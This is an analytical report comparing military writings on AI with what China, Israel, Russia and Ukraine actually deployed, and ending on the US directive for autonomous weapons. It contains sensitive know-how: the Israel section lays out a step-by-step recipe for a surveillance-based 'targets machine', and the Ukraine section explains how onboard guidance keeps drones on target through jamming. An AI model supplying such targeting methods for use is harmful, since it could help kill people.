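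A newer complaint is that frontline commanders must wait for orders. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that *PLA Daily* has run at least four articles since 30 July about letting them act without waiting. According to one article, forces in recent conflicts missed opportunities because troops had to seek permission "level by level". It proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow afterwards. Two air force researchers cited Ukraine's Delta system, whose users can strike inside an assigned area if they already have permission.

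The articles discuss other armies, but their authors clearly have the PLA in mind. Even so, the October authors insisted that major operations must stay under central command. Extra money won't remove this obstacle, because the party wants control over its officers. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, argues that the PLA's culture discourages departures from high-level policy. Xi has also purged the PLA's senior leadership, expelling more than 100 officials since 2022. The complaint is therefore better evidence of a lasting problem than of imminent reform. It may also push the PLA towards software that lets headquarters decide faster, which would suit the party better than trusting lieutenants to decide.

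### The 2025 parade and reports from 2026

On 3 September 2025 the PLA paraded unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and large underwater vehicles through Beijing. These systems fit the PLA's purchases, since vehicles were the largest group of AI contracts in 2020 and undersea systems appear in all the records. But decision-support software can't be paraded, so anyone judging the PLA's priorities by the parade alone would overestimate the importance of vehicles.

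Outsiders may also learn little about the machines the PLA displays. It showed a large underwater vehicle, the HSU-001, at its 2019 parade, but two years later Fedasiuk and colleagues could name only a university suspected of developing it. Displays also encourage people to describe desired abilities as existing ones, a habit Mattis warned about. Defense One (2025) reported on a display of an "AI-Enabled Synthetic Brigade" of armoured vehicles, drones and electronic warfare tools, and Chinese analysts were already claiming that such brigades surpassed American ones in digitization.

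Reports from 2026 bring the machines closer to service, but nearly all of them come from state media:

- In January, state television showed a navy unit practising against waves of attack drones, according to the Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026).
- In March, state television demonstrated the whole working process of a truck-launched drone swarm called Atlas for the first time.
- In August, China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) showed soldiers training with robot dogs and drones. In another official video, China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026), army drones scout and strike an unidentified unmanned vessel, with no indication of whether this was a drill.
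- The same month, as Liang (2026), in *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut*, reported, state television showed three types of air force drone supplying intelligence to the army, navy and missile force.

The air force footage comes closest to showing deployment, because such drones can fly real patrols in peacetime. It shows unmanned aircraft but not what AI contributes to them.

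Manufacturers claim more than the footage shows. In *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, Liang (2026) quotes the state-owned electronics group CETC as saying in September that drone swarms were moving from small demonstrations to "systematic deployment". CETC has an interest in saying so, as one of the biggest winners of the AI contracts that McFaul and colleagues counted, but it added that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being effective in combat. A *People's Daily* article summarised by Chinascope said in January that AI electronic warfare was moving from theory to active deployment. Units seem less advanced than these claims suggest. The Star reported in November, in *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026), that brigades were still experimenting with defences against drones, and analysts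 warned that the brigades were duplicating one another's work.

### Why most claims stay open

Purchases confirm what the PLA wants, but Probasco and colleagues say the requests don't show whether it adopted anything. For most military uses, operations can't show this either, because China has fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

Chinese writers therefore rely on other countries' wars. After the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, *PLA Daily* said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster (Liu, *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*). That campaign is evidence that AI can be useful in war, but not that the PLA can use it. ISW argues that the PLA's faith in intelligentized warfare shapes how it interprets foreign wars, so the lessons it draws may mostly confirm what it already believed.

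Cognitive operations are the main exception, because governments can conduct them in peacetime. China has run disinformation campaigns around Taiwan's elections and, according to reports that Probasco and colleagues cite, now uses generative AI in them. It is less clear whether the PLA or another part of the state runs these campaigns.

| Claim in the writings | Purchases | Public evidence of use | Score |
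|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises commanders | 15 contracts in 2020, varied requests in 2023–24 | None | Unresolved |
| AI finds ships and submarines | Many requests | Drone patrols, with AI's part unknown | Unresolved |
| AI helps shape opinion abroad | Requests for deepfakes and audience analysis | Reported against Taiwan | Probable hit |
| Machines fight machines | Swarm and robot prototypes | Displays and exercises | Unresolved |
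| AI monitors bases and perhaps soldiers (not foretold) | Many requests | Unknown | Possible miss |

The fairer verdict on the claim about machine war is unresolved, because the 2020 articles described how China would fight and did not predict that it would fight by 2025. A strict scorer could still call the claim a false alarm, since the articles' five-year horizon has passed without such a war. A blockade of Taiwan or a clash in the South China Sea would test some of the claims, but outsiders would see the drones and ships long before they learned which software had chosen where to send them.

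## Israel: an officer's book and the targeting systems

Unlike China, Israel has used AI in several recent wars, and one of its intelligence officers wrote a book about how to do it. *The Human-Machine Team* (Y.S., 2021) proposed a machine that would turn surveillance data into targets faster than any staff of analysts could. The officer signed it only as "Brigadier General Y.S." During the war in Gaza, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The Guardian then named him as Yossi Sariel.

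The same investigation described software that picked out people for the air force to kill. Much of what the book appears to have predicted was the author's description of things Israel already had or was building. Such disclosures can be more useful to outsiders than forecasts, but they are not evidence that officers can predict future developments.

### The targets machine

Y.S. wrote the book during a year at the US National Defense University in Washington. He writes that machines can find patterns in more data than people could read, while people understand context and ethics, so the two should learn from each other. He compares them to a *havruta*, a pair of partners in Jewish study who improve each other's ideas by arguing.

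His main military example is Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that he considered the largest threat to Israel. It had more than 100,000 rockets and kept its launchers among civilians. Israel could list launch sites before a war, but the list might be out of date within weeks, and once the fighting began, no number of analysts could produce new targets fast enough. He calls people "the bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

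His solution is a "targets machine", and he explains how to build one:

1. The military gathers images, phone data, social media connections and anything else it has on the area and its population.
2. Analysts, partly with the machine's help, choose features that might give a target away. A few should be strong ones from secret sources. Hundreds more can be weak, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member, changing phones every few months or moving house often.
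3. They check the model against targets they already know to be real, adjust it, and test it on data it has not seen. A match of 70% or 80% is usually good enough, he writes.
4. The machine then proposes places where launchers may be hidden and estimates whether fighters are there.

He asks readers to imagine 80,000 targets before a war and 1,500 new ones each day during it, about one a minute. He doesn't define a "match". If it means the share of proposals that are correct, 300 to 450 of each day's new targets would be wrong.

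Y.S. insists that people and machines would make the decisions together. He argues that knowing whether a launcher was manned would let the military strike at the right moment, with the least possible harm to civilians. But in a later chapter he asks whether Israel should kill people because a machine has chosen the time and place, and leaves the question open. He sets no rule on who must approve a target or how long they should take, so a scorer cannot check his claims about human control.

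### The Gospel and Lavender

A +972 investigation, extracted in Longreads (2023), reported that the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), a system that proposes buildings to strike, could generate targets "almost automatically". Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new machine had produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021. The military has publicised the Gospel, including on its own website in November 2023, but outsiders can't check how many of its targets were sound.

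*‘Lavender’* reports that the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and their homes as possible targets. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike (quoted in Longreads, 2024). According to The Conversation, a third program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to his family.

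The evidence for Lavender is thinner. Common Dreams notes that the account comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 did not name. Fortune (2024) reported that the magazine shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage isn't independent confirmation. The military told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants and that the system was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

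A colonel in Unit 8200 had already described such software in a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, which is hard to reconcile with this denial. He said it looked for Hamas operatives by comparing people with known members, and that Israel had used it in May 2021. He didn't call it Lavender, and he stressed that people made the decisions. So Israel very probably rates individuals with software, but the claim that the army relied on it almost completely in late 2023 depends on the six officers' accounts.

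| Feature | In the book | Reported from Gaza | Did it exist in 2021? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sites in bulk | 80,000 before a war, 1,500 more each day | The Gospel, 100 in a day | Yes, Israel used it that May |
| Rating individuals | To find lone attackers before they strike | Lavender, up to 37,000 people | Yes, on a smaller scale |
| Knowing who is at the target | To hit manned launchers and spare civilians | "Where's Daddy?", which reported when people went home | Unknown |
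| The war | Against Hezbollah, in 2035 | Against Hamas, in 2021 and from 2023 | One of the two |

### What Israel already had

The newest sources in the book's footnotes are from February 2019, so Y.S. probably wrote most of it about two years before it came out. He deserves more credit for foresight if we date the book from 2019, but several of its main ideas were already in use by then.

The rating of individuals is the clearest case. In October 2015 Israel faced a wave of attacks by people acting alone, with kitchen knives or family cars, and its intelligence agencies had no warning of them. Y.S. describes a response that had already been put into practice. People supplied the characteristics of earlier attackers, a machine searched for others who resembled them, and people checked the suspects and decided what to do. He writes that this helped to prevent tens of attacks every month, which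 outsiders can't verify. Lavender, as the officers described it, used much the same method on a whole population during a war, and the people it identified could be bombed instead of visited or arrested.

The military had also begun to reorganise before the book appeared. Y.S. urged it to create new units that would produce targets from big data, and it had set up a targets division in 2019. He also cites a 2014 article that Kochavi co-wrote on getting intelligence to soldiers at every level. Kochavi commanded the armed forces from 2019 to 2023, so their most senior officer had favoured related ideas for years.

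After the Gaza operation of May 2021, Israeli officers told reporters that AI had been a key part of the fighting. The Jerusalem Post called the operation the world's first AI war and named the Gospel among the programs that Unit 8200 had developed. Anyone who read the book after that month could learn more about such systems but could hardly count their existence as a successful prediction. Y.S. admits as much in his epilogue, where he writes that many of his ideas "are already here" and need moving from the edge of organisations to the centre.

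His figures for scale are closer to a forecast. The military reported hitting 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. Some of those targets must have come from older lists, and analysts may have found others without AI. Even so, the pace was far above the 50 a year that Kochavi remembered and well below Y.S.'s 1,500 a day. The comparison is rough because Y.S. was imagining a war with Hezbollah, which had a much bigger arsenal than Hamas. He was right that the pace would rise, but his number was probably too high for Gaza.

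He also forecast that within five years machines could take over more than 80% of the tasks of analysts who translate intercepted speech or study images. The forecast is specific enough to test, and the five years have passed counting from either date, but Israel publishes nothing that would show whether it was right.

### What the author did not foresee

In a passage on organising data, Y.S. writes that in war the military finds a place and then asks who is there, while to stop a terrorist it starts with a person and then looks for where that person is. If the officers' account is right, Israel used the second kind of search to choose what to bomb in Gaza: Lavender identified the person, and another program detected when he was at home. Y.S. had wanted to know who was at a target partly to spare civilians. According to the officers, the military used similar knowledge to strike men when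 their families were likely to be with them. A reader who trusted the book would have expected the main targets to be hidden rocket launchers, and would have been badly wrong about who would be killed.

The bigger surprise was the attack of 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas broke through the Gaza fence and killed about 1,200 people. Y.S. mentions Hamas mainly for its tunnels and for a series of Israeli operations that had ended without a clear result. Missing one particular attack is no great fault in a book about technology, but one of his three case studies is a "smart border", where machine learning would connect cameras, phone identities and drones to spot unusual activity. Israel finished a new barrier around Gaza in late 2021, with cameras, radar and remote-controlled guns, and the attackers used cheap drones to knock out some of that equipment. Outsiders don't know how closely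 the barrier followed his design, so it would be unfair to count this simply as a false alarm, but a reader persuaded by the book would have been too confident about the border.

The attack also tested Y.S.'s theory that the answer to almost any question is already in the data, and that analysts who can't find it have asked the wrong question. The New York Times reported that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack, and that an analyst in Unit 8200 warned in July 2023 that Hamas had rehearsed something very similar. More senior officers dismissed the warning. So Y.S. was right that the information was there, but a better targets machine would not have helped, because his colleagues were not prepared to believe it. He commanded Unit 8200 at the time, and in September 2024 he announced his resignation and accepted responsibility for his part in the failure.

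### Would a reader have picked it out in 2021?

Journalists singled out the book after learning about Lavender, which makes it a poor test of whether such writings predict deployment. The academic review by Ellison (2026), *Book Review The Human–Machine Team*, appeared five years after the book. A fairer test is whether readers had reason to believe the book when it was published.

Few practitioner texts combine an author's experience of building AI systems, specific detail and a way to fund the work, as *The Human-Machine Team* does. The publisher's description, reproduced by the Dutch bookshop Jongbloed, introduces the author as the commander of an elite intelligence unit who had won the Israel Defense Prize for an AI-based anti-terrorism project. A reader could therefore tell that he had access to secret systems and had already built one, though not which unit he ran. He was also unusually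 specific, down to the kinds of phone behaviour that the model should look for. And he argued that organisations should pay for AI out of their existing budgets, which matters because a commander can redirect some of his own money without waiting for parliament.

The book also had weaknesses as a predictor. The pen name made the author's claims hard to check, and the book was a private work that no headquarters had approved. It contains many proposals that nobody quotes now. Y.S. wanted a national "data carrier", modelled on the pipelines that bring water to cities, and laboratories for ideas that seem totally unrealistic today. He thought women should hold 51% of senior security posts. Scoring every proposal would give the book a much less impressive record than starting from Lavender and looking for passages that anticipated it.

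The baseline forecast in mid-2021 was that Israel would keep using the AI it had just used in Gaza, which newspaper readers could predict without the book. The book therefore added little on whether Israel would use AI. It was more useful on the method, because it showed outsiders how ordinary habits, such as changing phones, could count against a person. A reader who combined that chapter with the account of the anti-terrorism system could reasonably have expected Israel to use machines to rate individuals in its next war.

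A scorer could test whether Y.S. was unusually perceptive or just unusually senior by checking other officers' claims. His footnotes cite several articles from the October 2018 big data issue of an Israeli journal on intelligence methods. Some of the authors were serving officers who signed with an initial, as he did. The scorer could extract and check every claim in that issue, including those by officers who never went on to command Unit 8200.

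## Russia and Ukraine: AI in use before doctrine

Before February 2022, Russian officers and officials wrote a lot about military robots and AI, while Ukrainians published very little on either. Both armies have since put AI into weapons, most often as terminal guidance on cheap drones to counter jamming. The best-known Russian texts did not describe this use. Y.S. could write in detail about Israel's targeting software because he had worked on such systems, but volunteers and small firms built much of the software in this war, and they had no reason to write doctrine.

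### What Russian officers and officials wrote

In 2014 Russia adopted two concepts for military robots, one running to 2025 and the other to 2030, according to *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (Zysk 2023). Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian robotics at CNA, said at a 2020 event that officials explaining the defense ministry's interest in such robots always mentioned Russia's size, harsh climate, long border and demographic problems (CNAS, *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI*).

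Russian authors also watched the Americans. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey et al., 2021) quotes a Russian expert who wrote in 2016 that the US armed forces expected robots to make up 30% of their combat vehicles by 2030. The US Army had recently missed a similar target for 2015, so this expectation was weak evidence of what was coming. In 2018 General Gerasimov, whose 2013 article many Western readers had mistaken for a plan, said that future wars would involve broad use of new weapons, "including robotic ones", and that attacks on communications, reconnaissance and navigation systems would play a special role.

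The most useful text to score is an April 2021 article by Major General V.M. Burenok in *Military Thought*, the main journal of the Russian General Staff. Burenok was a reserve officer who had run a defence ministry institute that studies which weapons to develop and buy. Fink (2021), in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, summarises his list of uses:

- predicting accidents and equipment faults
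- robots with various levels of autonomy
- reconnaissance, including the sorting of sounds, images and electronic signals to identify targets
- command of forces and the distribution of targets among weapons
- forecasting what an enemy will do
- cyberattack and cyber defence
- propaganda, including bots
- planning of supplies and spare parts
- working out what future weapons should look like

He also expected swarms of drones that could destroy enemy equipment. His list was so long that it was likely to cover most of what happened, and he gave no dates or quantities.

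Burenok also made two testable predictions. He expected military AI to handle only narrow tasks for some time, because a system with a person's range of abilities would cost too much for what it delivered. He also thought AI would be easier to put into weapons than to use in commanding forces, since commanders have incomplete information and no two battles are alike. He ended by warning that letting a machine plan its own behaviour and rewrite its own algorithms was "a very risky path".

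Officials and companies were less careful. Chatham House (2021) reported that the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said Russia had to put AI into the weapons that would shape its future forces. In April 2021 Breaking Defense (2021) described a new Russian unit equipped with the Uran-9, a tracked combat robot that had given mixed results in Syria. Russia was also working on unmanned versions of its T-14 and T-72 tanks. That year the drone maker Kronshtadt promoted the Grom, an unmanned combat aircraft meant to lead a swarm of up to ten smaller drones.

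Russia adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI in July 2022, five months after the invasion. Zysk notes that it appears to be classified, so outsiders can't compare it with what Russia has deployed. Its date is also hard to interpret, because the staff may have drafted most of it before the war.

### Ukraine had almost nothing in writing

Ukraine had no official text of this kind to compare with events. In March 2025, three years into the full-scale war, it still had no legal or policy definition of autonomy or autonomous weapons, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the paper for CSIS, a Washington think tank, is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. The officers and officials she interviewed agreed that unmanned systems should replace soldiers in direct combat, but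 nobody had written a strategy for doing so.

A scorer who reads only official documents must therefore record nearly every Ukrainian use of AI as one the documents failed to predict. Someone who had talked to Ukrainian commanders and manufacturers would have predicted these uses much better. This suggests that the method is limited as well as the texts, because a force can have a clear and widely shared plan that it never writes down.

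### The first months of the war

*To Robot or Not to Robot?* (Bendett, 2022) compared Russia's earlier claims with what its forces were doing four months into the invasion. Drones had performed poorly at first, but by June they were central to how Russia fought. Crews used them to find targets and correct artillery fire, as they had practised in exercises. CNA estimated that Russia had more than 2,000 drones before the invasion, of which the Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone was probably the most numerous.

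Bendett found that most ground robot projects had not got past development and testing, though Russia was using a few Uran-6 and Kobra robots to clear mines and gather intelligence. He concluded that outside analysts had understood Russia's commitment to robotics well. That is fair for aerial drones, but Russia's commitment to ground robots was little help in predicting what troops would have.

Bendett also thought that Russia's exercises had helped cause its heavy drone losses. In the official accounts, the drones always found the enemy, and the side playing the enemy rarely took countermeasures. That side was often a band of "saboteurs" instead of a regular army with air defences. The organisers had fixed the result in advance, so the exercises were a poor basis for forecasting how well the drones would do.

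CNA's *ARMY 2022 Recap* (2022) describes an August arms show with fewer advanced systems than before, at which the ministry ordered more Orlan, Eleron and Orion drones, all already in use in Ukraine. The head of the ministry's new AI department told the state news agency TASS that feedback from the troops was helping to make weapons "more efficient and smarter" (*Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems*, 2022).

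### From jamming to onboard guidance

The weapon that changed most was the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from it. It needs a radio link, which both armies learned to jam. According to Bondar's study, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to jam whole areas. Ukraine's own jamming also brings down Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings can block the signal too, usually as the drone descends towards its target.

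Engineers responded by putting a small computer on the drone, usually a module about the size of a bar of soap that contains a chip, software and sometimes a camera. The pilot flies towards the target and selects it on the screen. The software then tracks the target in the video and steers the drone into it, even if the link to the pilot fails.

Early software could recognise targets from about 300 metres, which left almost no margin outside a 300-metre jamming zone. Bondar reports that the average range in combat has since grown to about a kilometre, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. A drone that locks on from that distance no longer needs its pilot when it enters the jamming zone.

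Onboard guidance was one response to jamming. Both armies also fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, though the cable adds weight and cuts range and payload. A forecaster in 2021 who expected heavy jamming could therefore have predicted that drone makers would look for a way around it, but not which one they would choose.

Even so, Gerasimov had said in one speech that future wars would bring both robotic weapons and attacks on communications. A reader could have inferred from this that the robots would have to work without a radio link, although the published summaries of Gerasimov's and Burenok's texts do not include that conclusion.

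American requirements were a worse guide. The US firm Skydio built its X2 drone to specifications the US military wrote in the early 2010s with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind. Jamming was a minor problem in those wars, so the drone used fixed radio frequencies. It did badly against Russian jammers in 2022, and Skydio had to design a successor after more than 30 visits to Ukraine.

### How much guidance improves the hit rate

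Most later accounts repeat figures from CSIS, which reports that drones hit their targets 70% to 80% of the time with autonomous navigation and 10% to 20% without it. Breaking Defense (2025) described this as a "three- or four-fold" improvement, which is near the low end of the 3.5- to eight-fold range these figures allow.

Bondar also reports that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The hit rates imply roughly the same savings, since an army needs five to ten drones on average for each hit at a rate of 10% to 20%, and fewer than two at 70% to 80%. The savings are therefore not independent evidence that the hit rates are right.

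The gain may be smaller for highly skilled pilots, who already hit 30% to 50% of the time without guidance. Guidance might multiply their hit rate by 1.4 to 2.7. The numbers come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who sell the modules. A guided drone counts as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius", not necessarily on a tank's weakest point. Nobody has published a controlled comparison, and units may have saved the new drones for targets that suited the technology.

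The benefit is probably largest for an army short of good pilots. Bondar found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice.

### How many guided drones there are

For most of the war, drones with AI were a small minority. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, equal to about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones it built that year. The share has almost certainly grown since. By March 2026 one Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, had reportedly delivered more than 50,000 of its guidance modules to frontline units.

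Vision of Humanity (2026) reports that drones caused 96% of Russia's 35,551 casualties in March 2026. These figures probably come from the Ukrainian side, and they count every kind of drone, including those that a pilot steered all the way, so they don't show how important AI was.

Russia's best-known guided weapon is the Lancet, a munition that circles until it has a target. Chatham House listed it among Russian drones in 2021, so outsiders could have anticipated its use. Vision of Humanity counts more than 4,000 Lancet strikes on Ukrainian equipment since July 2022 and says the upgraded version can choose its own targets from preset categories.

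CSIS's 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* is more cautious. It draws on an interview in which a Lancet operator says he can switch on a feature called "Ira" that takes over for the final approach. But when Ukrainian specialists examined video of a Lancet strike on a fast-moving naval drone, they thought a person had probably steered the Lancet to the end. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Lancets can guide themselves on the final approach, but only weak evidence that they choose their own targets.

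The Molniya is a cruder drone made of foam and plywood, but Russia launches it in larger numbers. In September 2025 Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model and about 400 Lancets. Russian volunteers designed the Molniya in garages, and its use in combat was first reported in May 2024. The state then paid for mass production. All the mass-produced versions have simple homing software, which follows a moving patch that stands out from its background and cannot tell a tank from a truck. A basic Molniya cost about $300 at first, and a version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000, while a Lancet costs around $50,000.

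Two other drones contain more powerful computers. Ukrainian specialists found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for running AI, in a Shahed-136, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia uses for long-range attacks. The computer shows that the drone could run image recognition, but not that it used it.

The evidence is stronger for the V2U. It carries the same type of computer and runs YOLOv5, a freely available program for recognising objects. V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 had modems that could have linked them to an operator. Those recovered in October and November had no communications equipment, so a person could not have approved the target in flight. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

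Groups of six or seven V2Us fly in formation and appear to recognise each other by marks painted on their wings, though CSIS treats this as an inference. In May 2025, seven reportedly left their planned route, circled a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* reports that Russian public statements stress AI's role in gathering and analysing data for a person's final decision. A reader who trusted those statements would not have expected the V2U.

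Budgets would have misled a forecaster as well. Zysk found that Russia's 2019 plan for AI called for 56.8 billion roubles over four years, while the version published in December 2022 allowed 24.6 billion over seven. She called the outlook bleak, partly because sanctions had cut off advanced chips. In January 2023 the Ministry of Digital Development insisted that sanctions had done no harm, because most algorithms were open to anyone. This was half right for the narrow kind of AI used in homing drones, since the software costs almost nothing and Western chips kept reaching Russia through other countries. American companies had made about 57% of the processors that CSIS counted in captured Russian drones.

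### Delta, microphones and ground robots

Ukraine's largest system for sharing battlefield information is Delta, which combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people on a digital map that soldiers can open on a phone or tablet. Volunteers brought AI into Delta. In 2022 a team later known as Avengers trained software to recognise Russian vehicles in footage from roadside cameras. After Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, the cameras had few Russian vehicles left to film, and the models became much less useful. The team switched to drone video and built a large collection of labelled images. Approved companies can train their own software on the collection without seeing all of it.

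In early 2025, people still did most of the analysis. The software ranked live video feeds so that analysts watched those showing fighting or large troop movements instead of empty fields. This fits well with Burenok's caution about AI in command, because commanders use Delta to see what is happening and make the decisions themselves.

Another Ukrainian system, Zvook, detects aircraft by sound. Its stations cost about $500 each and covered some 20,000 square kilometres by March 2025. The software distinguishes drones, helicopters and cruise missiles and puts a warning on Delta's map within about 12 seconds, with a false alarm rate of 1.6%. Burenok had listed sound classification among the world's priorities for military AI. Like the Soviet theorists Adamsky studied, this Russian author described what an opponent would later do.

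Drones that attack other drones have also become common. Ukraine uses them against Shaheds, and the Russian unit Rubikon has become better and better at bringing down Ukraine's heavy bomber drones. Zysk found that Russian developers were already working on vehicles to detect and counter drones, so this use was less surprising than the use of cheap homing drones.

Ground robots did eventually appear in combat, and the clearest examples are Ukrainian. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. Some vehicles carried machine guns and others cleared mines. Operators steered them all remotely, so the attack shows the value of robots more than of AI. Ukraine had approved 33 types of ground robot in the first nine months of that year. Vision of Humanity reports that by spring 2026 Ukraine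 had also captured a Russian position using only robots and drones. A deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist but that Ukraine had "partially implemented" autonomy "in some devices".

### New units first, manuals later

Russian volunteers organised drone training before the army did. In 2022 the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded Project Archangel with a few drone engineers and a course for pilots. It spread to about 20 Russian cities and occupied parts of Ukraine, and trained thousands of people while the army had no proper drone courses of its own. CSIS describes commanders from earlier wars who were slow to adapt, and others who had to push for drones against resistance from above.

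Russia's defence ministry copied what worked. In August 2024 it created Rubikon, a unit that both fights and teaches, and absorbed some of the best volunteer units into it. Ukrainian soldiers noticed that Russian tactics suddenly improved, with more attacks on the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drones relied on. In December 2024 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, which Russia set up in 2025 with Rubikon as its leading unit. The branch may open its own academy in 2027.

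Ukraine created its own Unmanned Systems Forces in 2024. Its officials also formally approved guidance modules as separate products, which made them easier to buy. In early 2025 the army was still working out procedures for using them. Many pilots got their first written instructions from the manufacturer. ZIR System, whose module can lock on to a target from a kilometre away, supplies written and video instructions and helps drone schools teach them.

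Jamming therefore came first, followed by onboard guidance, volunteers and firms, new units, and finally manuals. The place of manuals is the least certain, because armies can keep doctrine secret, as Russia probably has with its 2022 concept. Secret doctrine is unlikely to reverse the whole sequence, though, because nobody needs an academy or a standard course before the new weapon exists.

In a long war, some signs predict AI deployment better than doctrine does. An analyst in 2023 could have tracked how much each side was jamming, what small firms were selling, and which volunteer projects the state was starting to fund. These signs would be less useful in peacetime, because an army that isn't losing drones every day has much less reason to buy from small workshops.

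### Scoring the texts

The Russian texts did better on broad uses than on particular weapons. Undated claims again get five years.

| Claim | Due | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: combat ground robots in quantity | 2025 | Mostly tests, with a few robots for mine clearing in 2022 | False alarm |
| Burenok: robots with various levels of autonomy | April 2026 (assumed) | Lancet, Molniya and V2U in combat | Hit on use; no figure for scale |
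| Burenok: AI easier in weapons than in command | April 2026 (assumed) | Homing drones common, automated command unproven | Probable hit |
| Burenok: AI in propaganda | April 2026 (assumed) | A faked video of President Zelensky calling for surrender | Hit |
| Burenok: drone swarms | April 2026 (assumed) | Small groups of V2Us seem to coordinate | Hit only on a lenient reading |
| Kronshtadt: one aircraft leading ten drones | 2026 (assumed) | No evidence of use | False alarm |
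| Russia: 2022 concept for weapons with AI | 2027 (assumed) | Text secret | Unresolved |
| Homing software on cheap drones (not foretold) | None | Thousands of launches a month by 2025 | Miss |
| Ukraine: AI for drone video and for sound (no text) | None | In use | Miss |

The Kronshtadt claim deserves less weight than the others because it came from a company with a commercial interest. CSIS found no sign that the swarm had moved past the concept stage, although Russia has often sent unfinished weapons to the front. In 2023 Kronshtadt brought in a partner to write swarm software, and by August 2025 observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

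### Who expected cheap drones in large numbers

Some officers did expect cheap, numerous drones. Burenok's article in the General Staff's journal included swarms, and RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* describes growing agreement among Russian specialists that AI and robots could be a relatively cheap answer to expensive Western weapons. T.X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, had likewise argued since about 2014 that many small, cheap and smart weapons would beat a few very expensive ones.

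Their institutions mostly didn't act on it. Russia did put drone companies into its infantry and tank units, but that followed its experience in Syria, and those companies flew reconnaissance drones. In 2022 many Russian soldiers were using Chinese camera drones because the army had too few of its own. The Pentagon did not set out to buy thousands of cheap autonomous drones until the Replicator initiative in 2023.

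Ukraine offers the best case of an institution following a commander's text. On 1 February 2024 General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then commander-in-chief, published an essay on CNN's website arguing that unmanned systems were the best way to avoid a stalemate. Five days later President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of the Unmanned Systems Forces. Five days is too short for the essay alone to have caused the decision, and Ukrainian units had been flying small attack drones in large numbers for more than a year. Zelensky replaced Zaluzhnyi the same week.

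## Human control of weapons that select targets: written rules and practice

Russia's V2U drone probably chose its own targets. Outsiders had no published rule from which to anticipate it, because Russia's 2022 concept is secret. Other governments publish rules on weapons that select their own targets or explain their position at the United Nations, so researchers can compare those texts with practice. Clear breaches are hard to find, usually because the rule exempts the weapon or defines the banned type so narrowly that no army would want it.

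### The American directive

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued by Kathleen Hicks in January 2023. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a human in the loop, though many people think it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which CSIS published before the reissue, explained that the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons and that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. A commander who sends a weapon into a chosen area for a limited time, knowing what it will attack, may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody approves each target.

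How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends on how the directive classifies it. A weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action counts as autonomous, even if a supervisor could stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. So a drone that homes in on the truck its pilot marked is semi-autonomous, while one that searches for any truck to attack is autonomous.

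An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. They also check the plans for testing it against an enemy who adapts, the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, and a legal review. If engineers later substantially change the algorithms or the intended targets, the weapon needs new approvals.

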